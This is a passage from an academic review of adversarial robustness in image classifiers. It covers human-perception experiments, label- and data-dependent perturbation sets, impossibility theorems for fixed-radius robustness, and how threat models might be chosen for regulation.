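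In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that divide robust networks. Each picture led two of four ImageNet networks, all trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, to favour different classes, such as lion and golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to divide it from another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

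The networks' scores are weaker evidence against them than they appear. The two networks used to make each picture always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person, and the average over all four had to be about 50%. The scores show only that none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others.

Better evidence comes from 17 robust networks that Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, since these pictures were designed to produce disagreement.

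### Comparisons with the brain

Some researchers compare networks with brain activity rather than with people's answers. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied models that use a network's internal responses to predict activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. They fitted the models to brain scans of four people looking at photographs, then measured how far a small attack could shift the predicted activity.

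They used an ℓ2 radius of 5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255, which allow changes of similar ℓ2 size. The shifts under the two norms had a correlation of 0.97, although the ranking of the models changed slightly. The dual-norm rule may explain this close agreement, because it implies that the two shifts rise and fall together if the models' gradients are all spread over the pixels to a similar degree. An ℓ1 attack would be a harder test, because it depends on the gradient's largest value.

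McNeal and Ratan Murty also enlarged the attacks until every model's prediction shifted by the same amount. Attacks on the face region's predicted activity made pictures look either more or less face-like when the guiding network was robust. Much smaller attacks were enough for ordinary networks, and these did not visibly change the pictures. The study did not test whether the altered pictures change activity in a real brain.

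Recordings from monkeys give less support to the idea that robust networks process images as primates do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) compares networks with recordings from two visual areas in two macaques. For each pair of object categories, it finds the combination of neural responses that best separates the categories and uses that combination to score every image. It does the same for networks, then correlates the two sets of scores image by image.

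The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between ordinary networks and monkeys. Nine adversarially trained networks had a correlation of 0.27 with the monkeys but 0.69 with each other. Adversarial training seems to make networks use similar features, but not the ones these monkeys used.

### What human robustness depends on

The shifted handwritten 1 showed that no ℓp ball separates the changes that affect people from those that do not. There is little direct evidence on how people's robustness differs between norms, because none of these experiments tested people with matched ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Gaziv and colleagues report that ℓ∞-trained networks were much less effective than ℓ2-trained ones at steering people towards a chosen category. However, this result compares the networks that produced the attacks, and the two constraints gave similar-looking pictures.

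The radius clearly matters, since people's choices shifted more as it grew from 2/255 to 16/255. Viewing time seems to matter less than one might expect, at least above 100 milliseconds. The task has a large effect. An attack that reliably shifts people's choices between side-by-side pictures rarely changes the name they give to a single picture, and their agreement with a network can nearly vanish when the wrong labels are more plausible.

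A definition based on human perception therefore has to specify the viewing conditions, the question people are asked and how many of them must agree. Researchers already require different levels of agreement, as Tramèr and colleagues did for altered digits and Bartoldson and colleagues did for attacked CIFAR-10 images. Such thresholds can be as arbitrary as a perturbation radius, although the application sometimes determines them, as when a driver has to read a road sign at a glance.

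Even with all this fixed, the experiments mostly record people's answers, not the features they used to reach them. The narrow band of spatial frequencies that people rely on is only partial evidence of what those features are. People can judge whether an altered picture still fits its original label, but the robustness of a network's feature also depends on which of the pictures that keep their label an adversary is allowed to produce.

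## Definitions drawn from labels or data instead of a fixed norm

Several researchers have tried to use the true labels, or the positions of labelled examples, to define which changes an adversary may make. Their proposals are easiest to compare on a single image. The example here is a handwritten 3 from MNIST in which every pixel is black or white, and no two of the changes described below involve the same pixel.

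| Change to the 3 | Pixels changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicken the stroke | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rotate it slightly | 60 | 60 | 7.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Close the two gaps on the left | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 1 | 8 |

Any ball in these norms that contains the thickened or rotated 3 also contains the 8. A better perturbation set would include the thickened and rotated 3s but exclude the 8.

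### Comparison with an oracle

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, measure alterations by how much they matter to the oracle. They describe the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ as working in two steps: it extracts features from the image, and then assigns a class by a simple rule. Let $D_{\mathcal{O}}(x,x')$ be the distance between the oracle's features for two images. A model $f$ is strong-robust if, for a small radius $r$ and a small η,

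$$P\big(f(x)=f(x') \;\big|\; \mathcal{O}(x)=\mathcal{O}(x'),\; D_{\mathcal{O}}(x,x')<r\big) > 1-\eta .$$

The model must therefore nearly always give the same answer to two images that the oracle finds similar and puts in the same class. If the features people use hardly change when a 3 becomes thicker or tilts slightly, the model must keep its answer on both altered images. The requirement does not cover the 8, because it has a different label.

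This gives the right result for all three changes, but only if someone supplies $D_{\mathcal{O}}$ and $r$. An oracle can sometimes supply labels. For example, a virtual machine can run an altered PDF file and check whether it is still malicious. But this kind of oracle does not supply a distance, and nobody has a formula for the features people use. Wang and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm instead in their own image experiments.

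Their main theorem uses topology, which describes which points are near each other without measuring how near. According to the theorem, a model is strong-robust exactly when images that are close for the oracle are also close for the model:

$$D_{\mathcal{O}}(x,x')<r \;\Rightarrow\; D_f(x,x')<s ,$$

where $D_f$ is the distance between the model's own features for the two images and $s$ is another small threshold. Wang and colleagues describe this as the model having the "finer" topology, but the terms are the wrong way round. A finer topology separates more points, whereas this condition stops the model from separating points that the oracle treats as close.

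They conclude that using a single feature the oracle does not use is enough to keep a classifier from being strongly robust. If a digit classifier also reads a corner pixel, for example, an attacker can change that pixel without changing the digit people see. But the proof assumes that images far apart in the model's feature space always get different labels, which is false because two very different 3s can be far apart and get the same label. The conclusion also fails for a classifier that reads the corner pixel but gives it almost no weight, since changing the pixel would then be safe.

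They summarise a second corollary as "norm doesn't matter". If the model and the oracle share a feature space and each measures distance with a norm, the model is supposed to be strong-robust even if the norms differ. The proof relies on the equivalence of norms, which guarantees agreement only at sufficiently small distances. Suppose a person and a model both compare all 784 pixels of a digit, the person in ℓ∞ and the model in ℓ2. Changing every pixel by 0.1 is a small step for the person but a step of 2.8 for the model, more than half the size of the change that produces the 8.

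### Robustness without a stated radius

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) shows that this weakness is general. Suppose a classification counts as robust at an image if it stays the same within some radius, however small, and the radius may differ between images. Every norm then gives the same result, but almost every network passes, because its score for a class is normally a continuous function of the pixels. If an image scores above the threshold for "8", all sufficiently close images do too, however the network was trained. A network that changed its answer after a millionth of a grey level would count as robust, even though an ordinary image file cannot record a change that small.

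Requiring one fixed radius around every realistic image causes the opposite problem. Hornischer proves that if any realistic image can turn into any other through a continuous series of realistic images, a classification with this kind of robustness must apply to every image or to none. For example, gradually closing the gaps in a 3 turns it into an 8. If each step is smaller than the radius, the label cannot change at any step, so the finished 8 still counts as a 3. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it requires stability only around the test images and allows a network to fail on some of them.

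Hornischer suggests, as a compromise, calling a classification robust if it holds for randomly drawn nearby inputs with a probability above, say, 0.7. This definition would miss most adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues changed every value in CIFAR-10 images by ten grey levels. A standard convolutional network still classified 93.8% of the images correctly when they chose the direction of each change at random, but only 20.9% when they used the network's gradient to choose the directions.

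In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) follow another of Hornischer's suggestions and build the topology from human judgement instead of pixel distances. A person marks the clear examples of each class, and the smallest topology containing these marked sets defines the neighbourhoods. An image is robustly an 8 if it has a neighbourhood that contains only 8s.

Their worked example has five 8s and three 7s, and the person marks three of the 8s as clear. Only those three are robustly 8s, and none of the 7s is robust because the person didn't mark any. Having two clear circles is also a robust property, although nobody marked it, because exactly the three marked 8s have it.

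This method works for the example of the 3 if someone marks the original, thickened and rotated versions as clear 3s, but the result just repeats that person's decision. To extend the marks to new images, Pichler and Tagliaferri propose training a classifier with separate labels for clear and ordinary examples, but an adversary could attack that classifier too. Their logic also has no measure of how robust a classification is, and they leave that to future work.

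### Counting only changes that keep the label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep the norm ball but remove every alteration that changes the true label. The label comes from a base classifier $g$, which could be human vision. The adversarial risk of a classifier $f$ is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}} \mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)\ne g(x)] - \mathbb{1}[f(x)\ne g(x)]\Big],$$

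where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second term leaves out images that $f$ gets wrong before any attack, since these already count as ordinary errors.

With this definition, an ℓ2 radius of 8 works for the 3. The ball contains all three altered images, and the condition on $g$ excludes the one that is now an 8. The definition does not penalize a classifier that correctly answers "8" once the gaps are closed, but it also does not penalize one that still answers "3", so it does not detect the excessive invariance behind invariance-based adversarial examples.

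Suggala and colleagues prove that this kind of robustness need not reduce accuracy. When $g$ is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class for each input, it has the lowest possible ordinary error. Its adversarial risk is also zero, because that risk requires a disagreement with $g$. Any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary error and adversarial risk is therefore also Bayes-optimal.

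The usual definition guarantees this only if almost no input lies within ε of another input with a different Bayes-optimal label. To show what happens otherwise, Suggala and colleagues placed inputs in two squares separated by a gap of 2 and gave 30% of the inputs in each square the wrong label, which made 30% the lowest possible error. Linear classifiers trained with the usual definition kept their error at 30% up to an ℓ∞ radius of 1, where perturbed inputs from the two squares can meet in the middle of the gap. At larger radii, their error could rise.

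The same restriction can apply to individual features. In the oracle task of Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, the feature that defines the true class had a robust usefulness of −0.2 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6, while the coincidental feature, which matches the class 99% of the time, had 0.38. If the adversary may not change the true class, it can push the defining feature towards zero but not past it, so that feature's robust usefulness rises to 0, while the coincidental feature's stays at 0.38.

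A classifier that uses the sign of the defining feature now makes no errors, while one that uses the coincidental feature has a 1% error rate. The restriction therefore ranks the two classifiers correctly but not the two features, because the adversary can still move an input up to the boundary between classes.

The norm and the radius still have to be chosen. Without a radius, the adversary could replace a 3 with any other 3, so a classifier that misclassified a single 3 would fail on all of them.

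The choice of $g$ also matters, because the Bayes-optimal rule is fixed only where data occur. Suggala and colleagues consider data that vary in only a few of many coordinates. Training by gradient descent from random weights does not change the weights on the unused coordinates, because no training example affects them. The resulting classifier is as accurate as possible on ordinary data, but small changes to the unused coordinates can fool it on at least 95% of inputs. This figure assumes that the true label does not depend on those coordinates, which cannot be checked from the data alone.

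### Radii that adapt to the data

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, settle what happens outside the data by giving each point there the label of the nearest point inside it. Each input $x$ then gets its own perturbation set,

$$V_x = \{x' : \rho(x,x') < \rho(x', Z)\},$$

where ρ is a distance and $Z$ is the set of inputs in the data where the opposite class is at least as probable. An altered input is allowed if it is closer to $x$ than to anything in $Z$.

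The resulting classifier is as accurate as the Bayes-optimal one, even if it must give the same prediction throughout $V_x$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions around every input, although one may have larger regions around some inputs. With enough data, nearest-neighbour classifiers approach this ideal, provided that the number of neighbours they use grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples.

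Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give a simple example of why one radius does not suit all inputs. Two points of opposite classes lie 0.2 apart on the left of a plane, and two more lie 1.1 apart on the right. Because of the pair on the left, no classifier can get all four right and be robust at a radius above 0.1. But at a radius of 0.1, a horizontal line that passes very close to one of the points on the right gets a perfect score, even though a much wider margin is possible there.

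They instead set the radius around each training example to a fraction $c$ of its distance to the nearest example of another class. With $c = 1/2$, the radii are 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. For any $c$ up to 1/2, balls around examples of different classes cannot overlap, because neither ball reaches past the midpoint between them.

Suppose the nearest example of another class to the 3 is the 8, at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5. The largest radius is then about 2.2. This radius excludes the 8, but also the thickened and rotated 3s.

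The region $V_x$ can extend further because it is not a ball. In ℓ2, an alteration δ stays inside it if, for every example $z$ of another class,

$$\delta \cdot (z-x) < \tfrac12\|z-x\|_2^2 .$$

Only the part of δ that points towards $z$ matters. Thickening and rotation don't change the gaps, so when $z$ is the 8, the left side is 0 for both, and $V_x$ includes the thickened and rotated images. Closing the gaps produces the 8 and makes the left side 20 and the right side 10, so $V_x$ excludes the 8.

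However, this result depends on which other examples are in the data. Suppose the data also contain a correctly labelled thick 8, which differs from the original 3 by the 40 pixels of thickening and the 20 that close the gaps. For the thickened 3, the left side is now 40 and the right side is 30, so $V_x$ no longer includes it, even though the thickening is harmless. The classifier may still handle thick 3s correctly if the data include some, but robustness at the thin 3 no longer guarantees that it will.

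Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also allow the distance ρ to be any metric. In ℓ∞, any two different black-and-white images are exactly 1 apart. The thickened 3 is then no closer to the original than to the 8, so $V_x$ excludes it even without the thick 8.

### Projected displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, also measure how far an alteration points towards other classes. They call a direction $u$ of Euclidean length 1 unsafe at an image $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the true class. Let $b(x,u)$ be the distance one can move along $u$ before the class first changes. The projected displacement of an alteration δ is

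$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta) = \sup_{u \text{ unsafe}} \frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\,0)}{b(x,u)} .$$

This definition measures how far the perturbation δ moves the image in each unsafe direction, as a fraction of the distance in that direction at which the class changes. The threat of δ is the largest of these fractions.

In this exact form, every alteration that changes the class has a threat of at least 1, because its own direction is unsafe and it moves the image at least as far as the point where the class changes. A threshold below 1 therefore excludes every such alteration.

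The converse does not hold. Suppose the class changes halfway along the line from the thin 3 to the thick 8, 3.9 units from the 3. That line is an unsafe direction, and thickening the 3 moves it 5.2 units in that direction. The threat is 5.2/3.9, or about 1.3, so a threshold of 1 rules out thickening even though the digit is still a 3. When the class changes halfway to every image of another class, the alterations with a threat below 1 are the same as those in $V_x$ under ℓ2.

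Nobody knows the exact boundaries between classes, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes. In one example they altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways. Three added noise, added motion blur or changed the colour saturation, and the fourth produced a different class. All four alterations had an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, so no ℓ∞ radius can separate the harmless ones from the harmful one. The projected displacement reflected how close each altered picture was to another class.

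On ImageNet, they report that the set of perturbations with a small projected displacement threat includes strong noise, blur and compression but excludes changes of class. They found that projected displacement does this about as well as DreamSim, a network-based distance tuned on human judgements of similarity, without needing a trained network or human ratings.

The estimate lacks the exact version's guarantee. It assigns zero threat to any change at right angles to all the estimated directions, even one that turns the 3 into an 8 in a style absent from the training images. The method also depends on the researchers' choice of threshold and training images, and its projection assumes Euclidean geometry. Muthukumar and colleagues present some of this freedom as an advantage, because users can give less weight to confusions between related classes or more weight to part of the picture.

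### Usefulness across learning methods

Ilyas and colleagues showed that an ordinary classifier trained on labels can learn from non-robust features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) test whether these features remain useful under other ways of learning, including diffusion models and contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same. A feature that is useful under only one method would be a shortcut specific to that method.

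They found that non-robust features were much less useful under methods that learn without labels, while robust features and ordinary images remained useful. They also found that networks trained in the ordinary way on robust features were largely non-robust under AutoAttack.

In the example of the 3, the closed gaps should pass this test, because any method that represents the shapes of digits has to represent them. A faint pattern that makes one classifier output "8" would probably fail, but it could still be related to the class. Methods that learn without labels are unlikely to represent a faint pattern, however well it predicts the label, because it accounts for so little of the image.

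The test measures a feature's usefulness on unaltered images, not under attack, so it also does not replace the threat model. A researcher who uses the test must still choose the perturbation ball that separates robust from non-robust features and the learning methods under which a feature has to be useful.

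## Whether robustness can be defined without a threat model

The definitions based on human perception, labels and data each left researchers something to choose, such as a viewing time, a radius or a set of examples. That could be a fault of those particular definitions, but there is also a general argument that every definition must depend on a threat model:

1. A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the input changes.
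2. No feature still predicts the label after every possible change, because one possible change is to replace the image with any other.
3. A definition under which some features are robust must therefore restrict the changes.
4. Any restricted class of changes is a threat model.
5. Robustness therefore depends on a threat model.

### Relative but not necessarily arbitrary

The argument's weak point is its claim that any restricted class of changes is a threat model. If "threat model" means any set of allowed changes, the claim is true by definition, but nothing follows about how the set was chosen. If it means a measure of size and a radius, as in most experiments, the claim is false, because the class of all changes that preserve what a picture shows has neither. The argument therefore proves that robustness is relative to a class of changes, but not that the choice of class is arbitrary.

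Learning theory does not help in choosing a perturbation set. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) allows the perturbation set to be any known function that assigns a set of altered inputs to each input. It proves that even for the least favourable function, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more training examples than ordinary learning. Because this result holds for every perturbation set, it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

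A classifier can be robust without a specified perturbation set if it may decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that makes few errors on arbitrary test inputs, even ones chosen by an adversary with full knowledge of the system. The algorithm sees the unlabelled test inputs in advance. It rarely declines to classify ordinary inputs, but it may decline every altered one. This approach does not work for features, because a feature by definition has a value for every input.

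### The circularity objection

Changes that preserve the meaning of an image are the most natural candidates for a privileged class. Suppose the adversary may replace an image with any other image that people give the same label. With two equally common classes, the adversary does best by replacing every image of class +1 with the one that has the lowest feature value, and every image of class −1 with the one that has the highest. The robust usefulness of a feature $f$ is then

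$$\tfrac12\Big(\inf_{\mathcal{O}(x)=+1} f(x) \;-\; \sup_{\mathcal{O}(x)=-1} f(x)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{O}(x)$ is the label people give. This is positive only if every image of class +1 has a higher feature value than every image of class −1. In other words, a robust feature has to determine the label without exception.

For example, counting closed loops separates nearly all handwritten 8s from 3s. But some 8s have a small gap in one loop, and some 3s end in a decorative curl that forms a loop. One such pair makes the feature non-robust. Robustness then means the same thing as correctness, and the definition no longer distinguishes a feature that fails on a few odd digits from one that fails after a faint change to any digit.

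Definitions of adversarial examples have the same problem. Goodfellow (2018) prefers to define them as inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small or imperceptible. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as covering any input created to make the classifier disagree with the oracle. Under this definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples only if it classifies every input correctly.

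*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes two requirements that researchers often conflate. One requires a classifier to label every altered input correctly, and the other requires it to give every altered input the original input's true label. The two requirements are identical if none of the allowed changes affect the true label.

The objection also has a practical version. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers could easily model the human oracle, they would hardly need to train a classifier.

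### Changes known in advance to be harmless

The best reply is to use a smaller class, containing only changes that people know to be harmless before they see the result. For example, people know that dimming a photograph slightly or turning it by two degrees will almost never change what it shows. Tramèr and colleagues relied on this kind of knowledge when they rotated and shifted digits to search for invariance-based adversarial examples.

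With this class, robustness again does not imply correctness. A classifier that always answers "cat" is perfectly robust to dimming, but it is usually wrong. A feature that is only moderately useful can also remain just as useful when the picture is rotated by two degrees.

The reply justifies including certain changes in the perturbation set, but it does not supply a complete list. Enlarging the set never makes a feature more robust, so a failure under a known harmless change shows that the feature is not robust, whatever other changes are added. But a feature that withstands every change on the list may still fail under a harmless one that nobody has thought of.

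Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. The change matters if the task is to name the digit, but not if it is to tell odd digits from even ones.

### Hornischer's theorem

Even a perfect choice of perturbation set would not solve the problem raised by Hornischer's theorem, mentioned in the previous section. If a continuous path of realistic images connects any two realistic images, an answer can be robust within a fixed distance ε everywhere only if the network gives that answer on all realistic images or on none.

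To prove this, suppose that the network's answer "2" is robust everywhere, and that the network gives this answer on one image but not on another.

1. Take a continuous path of realistic images from the first image to the other.
2. Divide the path into steps so small that neighbouring images are less than ε apart. If the path has an ℓ2 length of 10 and ε is 0.5, 21 equal steps are enough.
3. The network answers "2" on the first image, so by robustness it also answers "2" on the next one. That image is realistic too, so the same reasoning applies to the one after it.
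4. The network therefore answers "2" on the final image, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument works for any notion of similarity that can link the images in a chain, including human perception. Suppose a 2 turns into a 3 through hundreds of changes, each too small to notice. People call the first image a 2 and the last a 3, so somewhere their answer must change between two images that they can't tell apart. This is true even if some images in the middle look like neither digit, because the answer then changes from "2" to "neither". The ideal perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes that an unnoticeable change never affects the label, which can't be true of every change in the chain.

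Hornischer compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If the person could know they felt cold whenever they did, and knowing it required still feeling cold a millisecond later, they would still feel cold at noon.

Hornischer states the theorem for any metric, but the proof also requires the distance between images to shrink to zero as their pixels become more alike. The conclusion could fail for a metric that adds 1 to the distance between any two images with different labels, since an image of a 2 would then always be at least 1 away from an image of a 3. But building this metric requires knowing every label, so the circularity objection applies to it.

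Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar result for classifiers that accept every possible input, even unrealistic ones. One of their examples has a single input variable and a cut-off at about 0.695. However small ε is, there are two inputs on either side of the cut-off that are less than ε apart and get different classes. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. This is too strong, because most certificates cover only particular test images, not every possible input.

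### Gaps between classes

The theorem does not apply if realistic images fall into separate groups more than ε apart, since a network can change its answer in the gaps. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) looked for such gaps in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a reduced ImageNet. With a few exceptions, images of different classes were at least three to seven times as far apart as the usual attack radius. In SVHN, the researchers had to leave out three of 73,257 images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture. The smallest distance between images of different classes was then 0.094, compared with a usual radius of 0.031.

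However, the theorem concerns all realistic images, but any finite collection of images has gaps. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large version might not contain the in-between shapes that people can still read. The gaps may therefore come from how people collected the data. Whether a gap is wide enough also depends on the norm and radius.

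A network can create its own gaps between classes by leaving some inputs unclassified. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output that means "cannot certify". The method limits how fast the network's class scores can change, and the network gives the extra output whenever a small change to the input might let another class overtake the leading one. Two images within ε of each other therefore never get different digits. On MNIST, the network classified 63% of test digits correctly with a guarantee at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

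This guarantee is weaker than the robustness in Hornischer's theorem. On the chain from 2 to 3, the network still answers "2" for one image and refuses to answer for a very similar one. A network that refuses everything also satisfies the definition.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only on inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. The drawback is that the set of inputs covered by the definition then depends partly on the network being tested.

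### Variable radii and probabilities

The radius can also vary from image to image and shrink to zero where the answer changes. As the previous section explained, the choice of norm then makes no difference, but almost every network passes the test. A minimum radius would make the test meaningful, and the theorem would apply again.

Probabilistic robustness requires only that most random changes leave the answer unchanged. Hornischer shows with two images, A and B, that this definition can avoid triviality. The network answers "2" on A only, and an answer is robust if it holds after a random change with probability at least two thirds. A random change to A gives A again with probability 3/4, so "2" is robust there. A random change to B gives either image with probability 1/2, so neither "2" nor "not 2" is robust on B. The answer "2" is therefore robust wherever the network gives it, although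 the network does not give it everywhere.

Requiring only that the answer survive random changes with a certain probability works less well when the images form a continuous chain. Suppose the images lie along a line, and random changes move an image along it by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. For an image at a distance σ from the point where the answer changes, the answer stays the same with probability 84%, but at a distance of σ/4 the probability is only 60%. If the required probability is 70%, every image within about σ/2 of that point fails.

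Under a probabilistic definition of robustness, a researcher must also choose the distribution of random changes and the required probability, which together act as a new threat model. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) adds that such definitions are harder to interpret, because they can involve the probability that another probability stays below some tolerance.

### Why features can be robust on average

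The theorem does not apply to the standard definition of a robust feature, because that definition averages over inputs and so does not require the feature to have the right sign on every image.

Suppose the input is a single number, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the label is its sign. The inputs are connected, so there is no gap between the classes. The feature is the input scaled to variance one, and its usefulness is 0.87. An adversary who can move the input by 0.1 reduces this to 0.69, so the feature is robust. The adversary can still reverse the feature's sign on the 10% of inputs closest to zero, and the theorem guarantees that some such inputs exist.

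*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) relies on the same leeway for classifiers. A good robust classifier requires very little overlap between one class and the region within ε of another, but the overlap need not be zero.

The average still depends on the threat model. If the adversary can move the input by 0.5, the robust usefulness of the feature in the example falls to zero. The average also depends on how common inputs near the boundary are.

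### Real patterns and artefacts

If we use human perception to decide which changes are harmless, a pattern that people can't see will usually count as non-robust. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether such patterns are real properties of the world or artefacts, by-products of how a system processes its input. An artefact can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare shows where the light source is, although its shape comes partly from the lens. Buckner used to get a visual migraine aura when cycling through a certain forest in sunlight, and the aura was a perfect sign of being there even though it was not a property of the forest.

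A pattern is not an artefact just because some perceivers can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people can't. Buckner counts these contrasts as real, even though detecting them depends on the perceiver.

Whether a feature is robust can depend on whose perception limits the adversary. Suppose photographs record a colour that birds can see and people can't, and two species differ clearly in that colour but in nothing else. If the adversary may make any change that people can't notice, it can erase the difference, so the feature is non-robust. If it may make only changes that birds can't notice, the difference survives, so the feature is robust. The photographs and labels are the same in both cases.

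Buckner describes non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, which hides that robustness depends on the perturbation set. Under the formal definition, a feature can be robust or non-robust whether or not people can see it.

Buckner also argues that whether something is an artefact depends on its purpose. Lens flares are usually a flaw, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately added them to a *Star Trek* film. To identify artefacts, Buckner suggests tracing what produces each kind of feature, checking whether different learning methods find it, and testing whether changing it has the expected effects. The last test suits the study of proteins better than the classification of photographs, because altering part of a protein may change how it folds, while altering a photograph's pixels never changes the animal it shows.

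Li and colleagues' comparison of learning methods is close to the second of these tests. For each of four methods, they measured accuracy using only robust features and using only non-robust features, then divided each by the method's accuracy using ordinary images. The lowest ratios were 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones on CIFAR-10, and 0.67 and 0.13 on TinyImageNet. This suggests that the non-robust features are partly artefacts of learning from labels. But Li and colleagues extracted both kinds of feature from networks that learned from labels, which may have favoured patterns useful only to such networks.

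### Choosing the set to fit the use

Pluralists accept that no perturbation set is right for every purpose, and hold that the choice should depend on the intended use. For example, Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network did better than an ordinary one on noisy images but worse on foggy ones. Which network is more robust for a given camera depends on whether the camera's images will be noisy or foggy, which its designer can investigate.

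The question matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness without saying how to measure it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a provider must state what should stay stable and under which changes. An existing standard for neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, a requirement that no useful feature can meet.

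Tamponi and colleagues say that the use, the data and the model should determine which changes are relevant to robustness. Resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car, but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. A medical system may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms, more specific ones for each field, and a public collection of tests that providers can add to. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly defines a robustness claim as one that names the system, the conditions and the criteria for acceptable behaviour.

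Letting the model influence the choice of perturbations makes models harder to compare, and a provider could favour tests that its own model passes. Standards for each field would limit this freedom. The intended use also determines which attacks matter besides perturbed inputs. Zhao notes that training a network to resist altered inputs may do nothing against an attacker who corrupts its training data.

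Pluralism works best for a complete system with a known use. It is harder to apply to features, because the same feature can be used in many systems, and researchers often study features without any application in mind. The research question can still guide the choice of threat model. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether networks rely on patterns that people do not perceive. A small ℓ2 ball suits that question, although it would be little help to an engineer trying to predict how a camera performs in fog.
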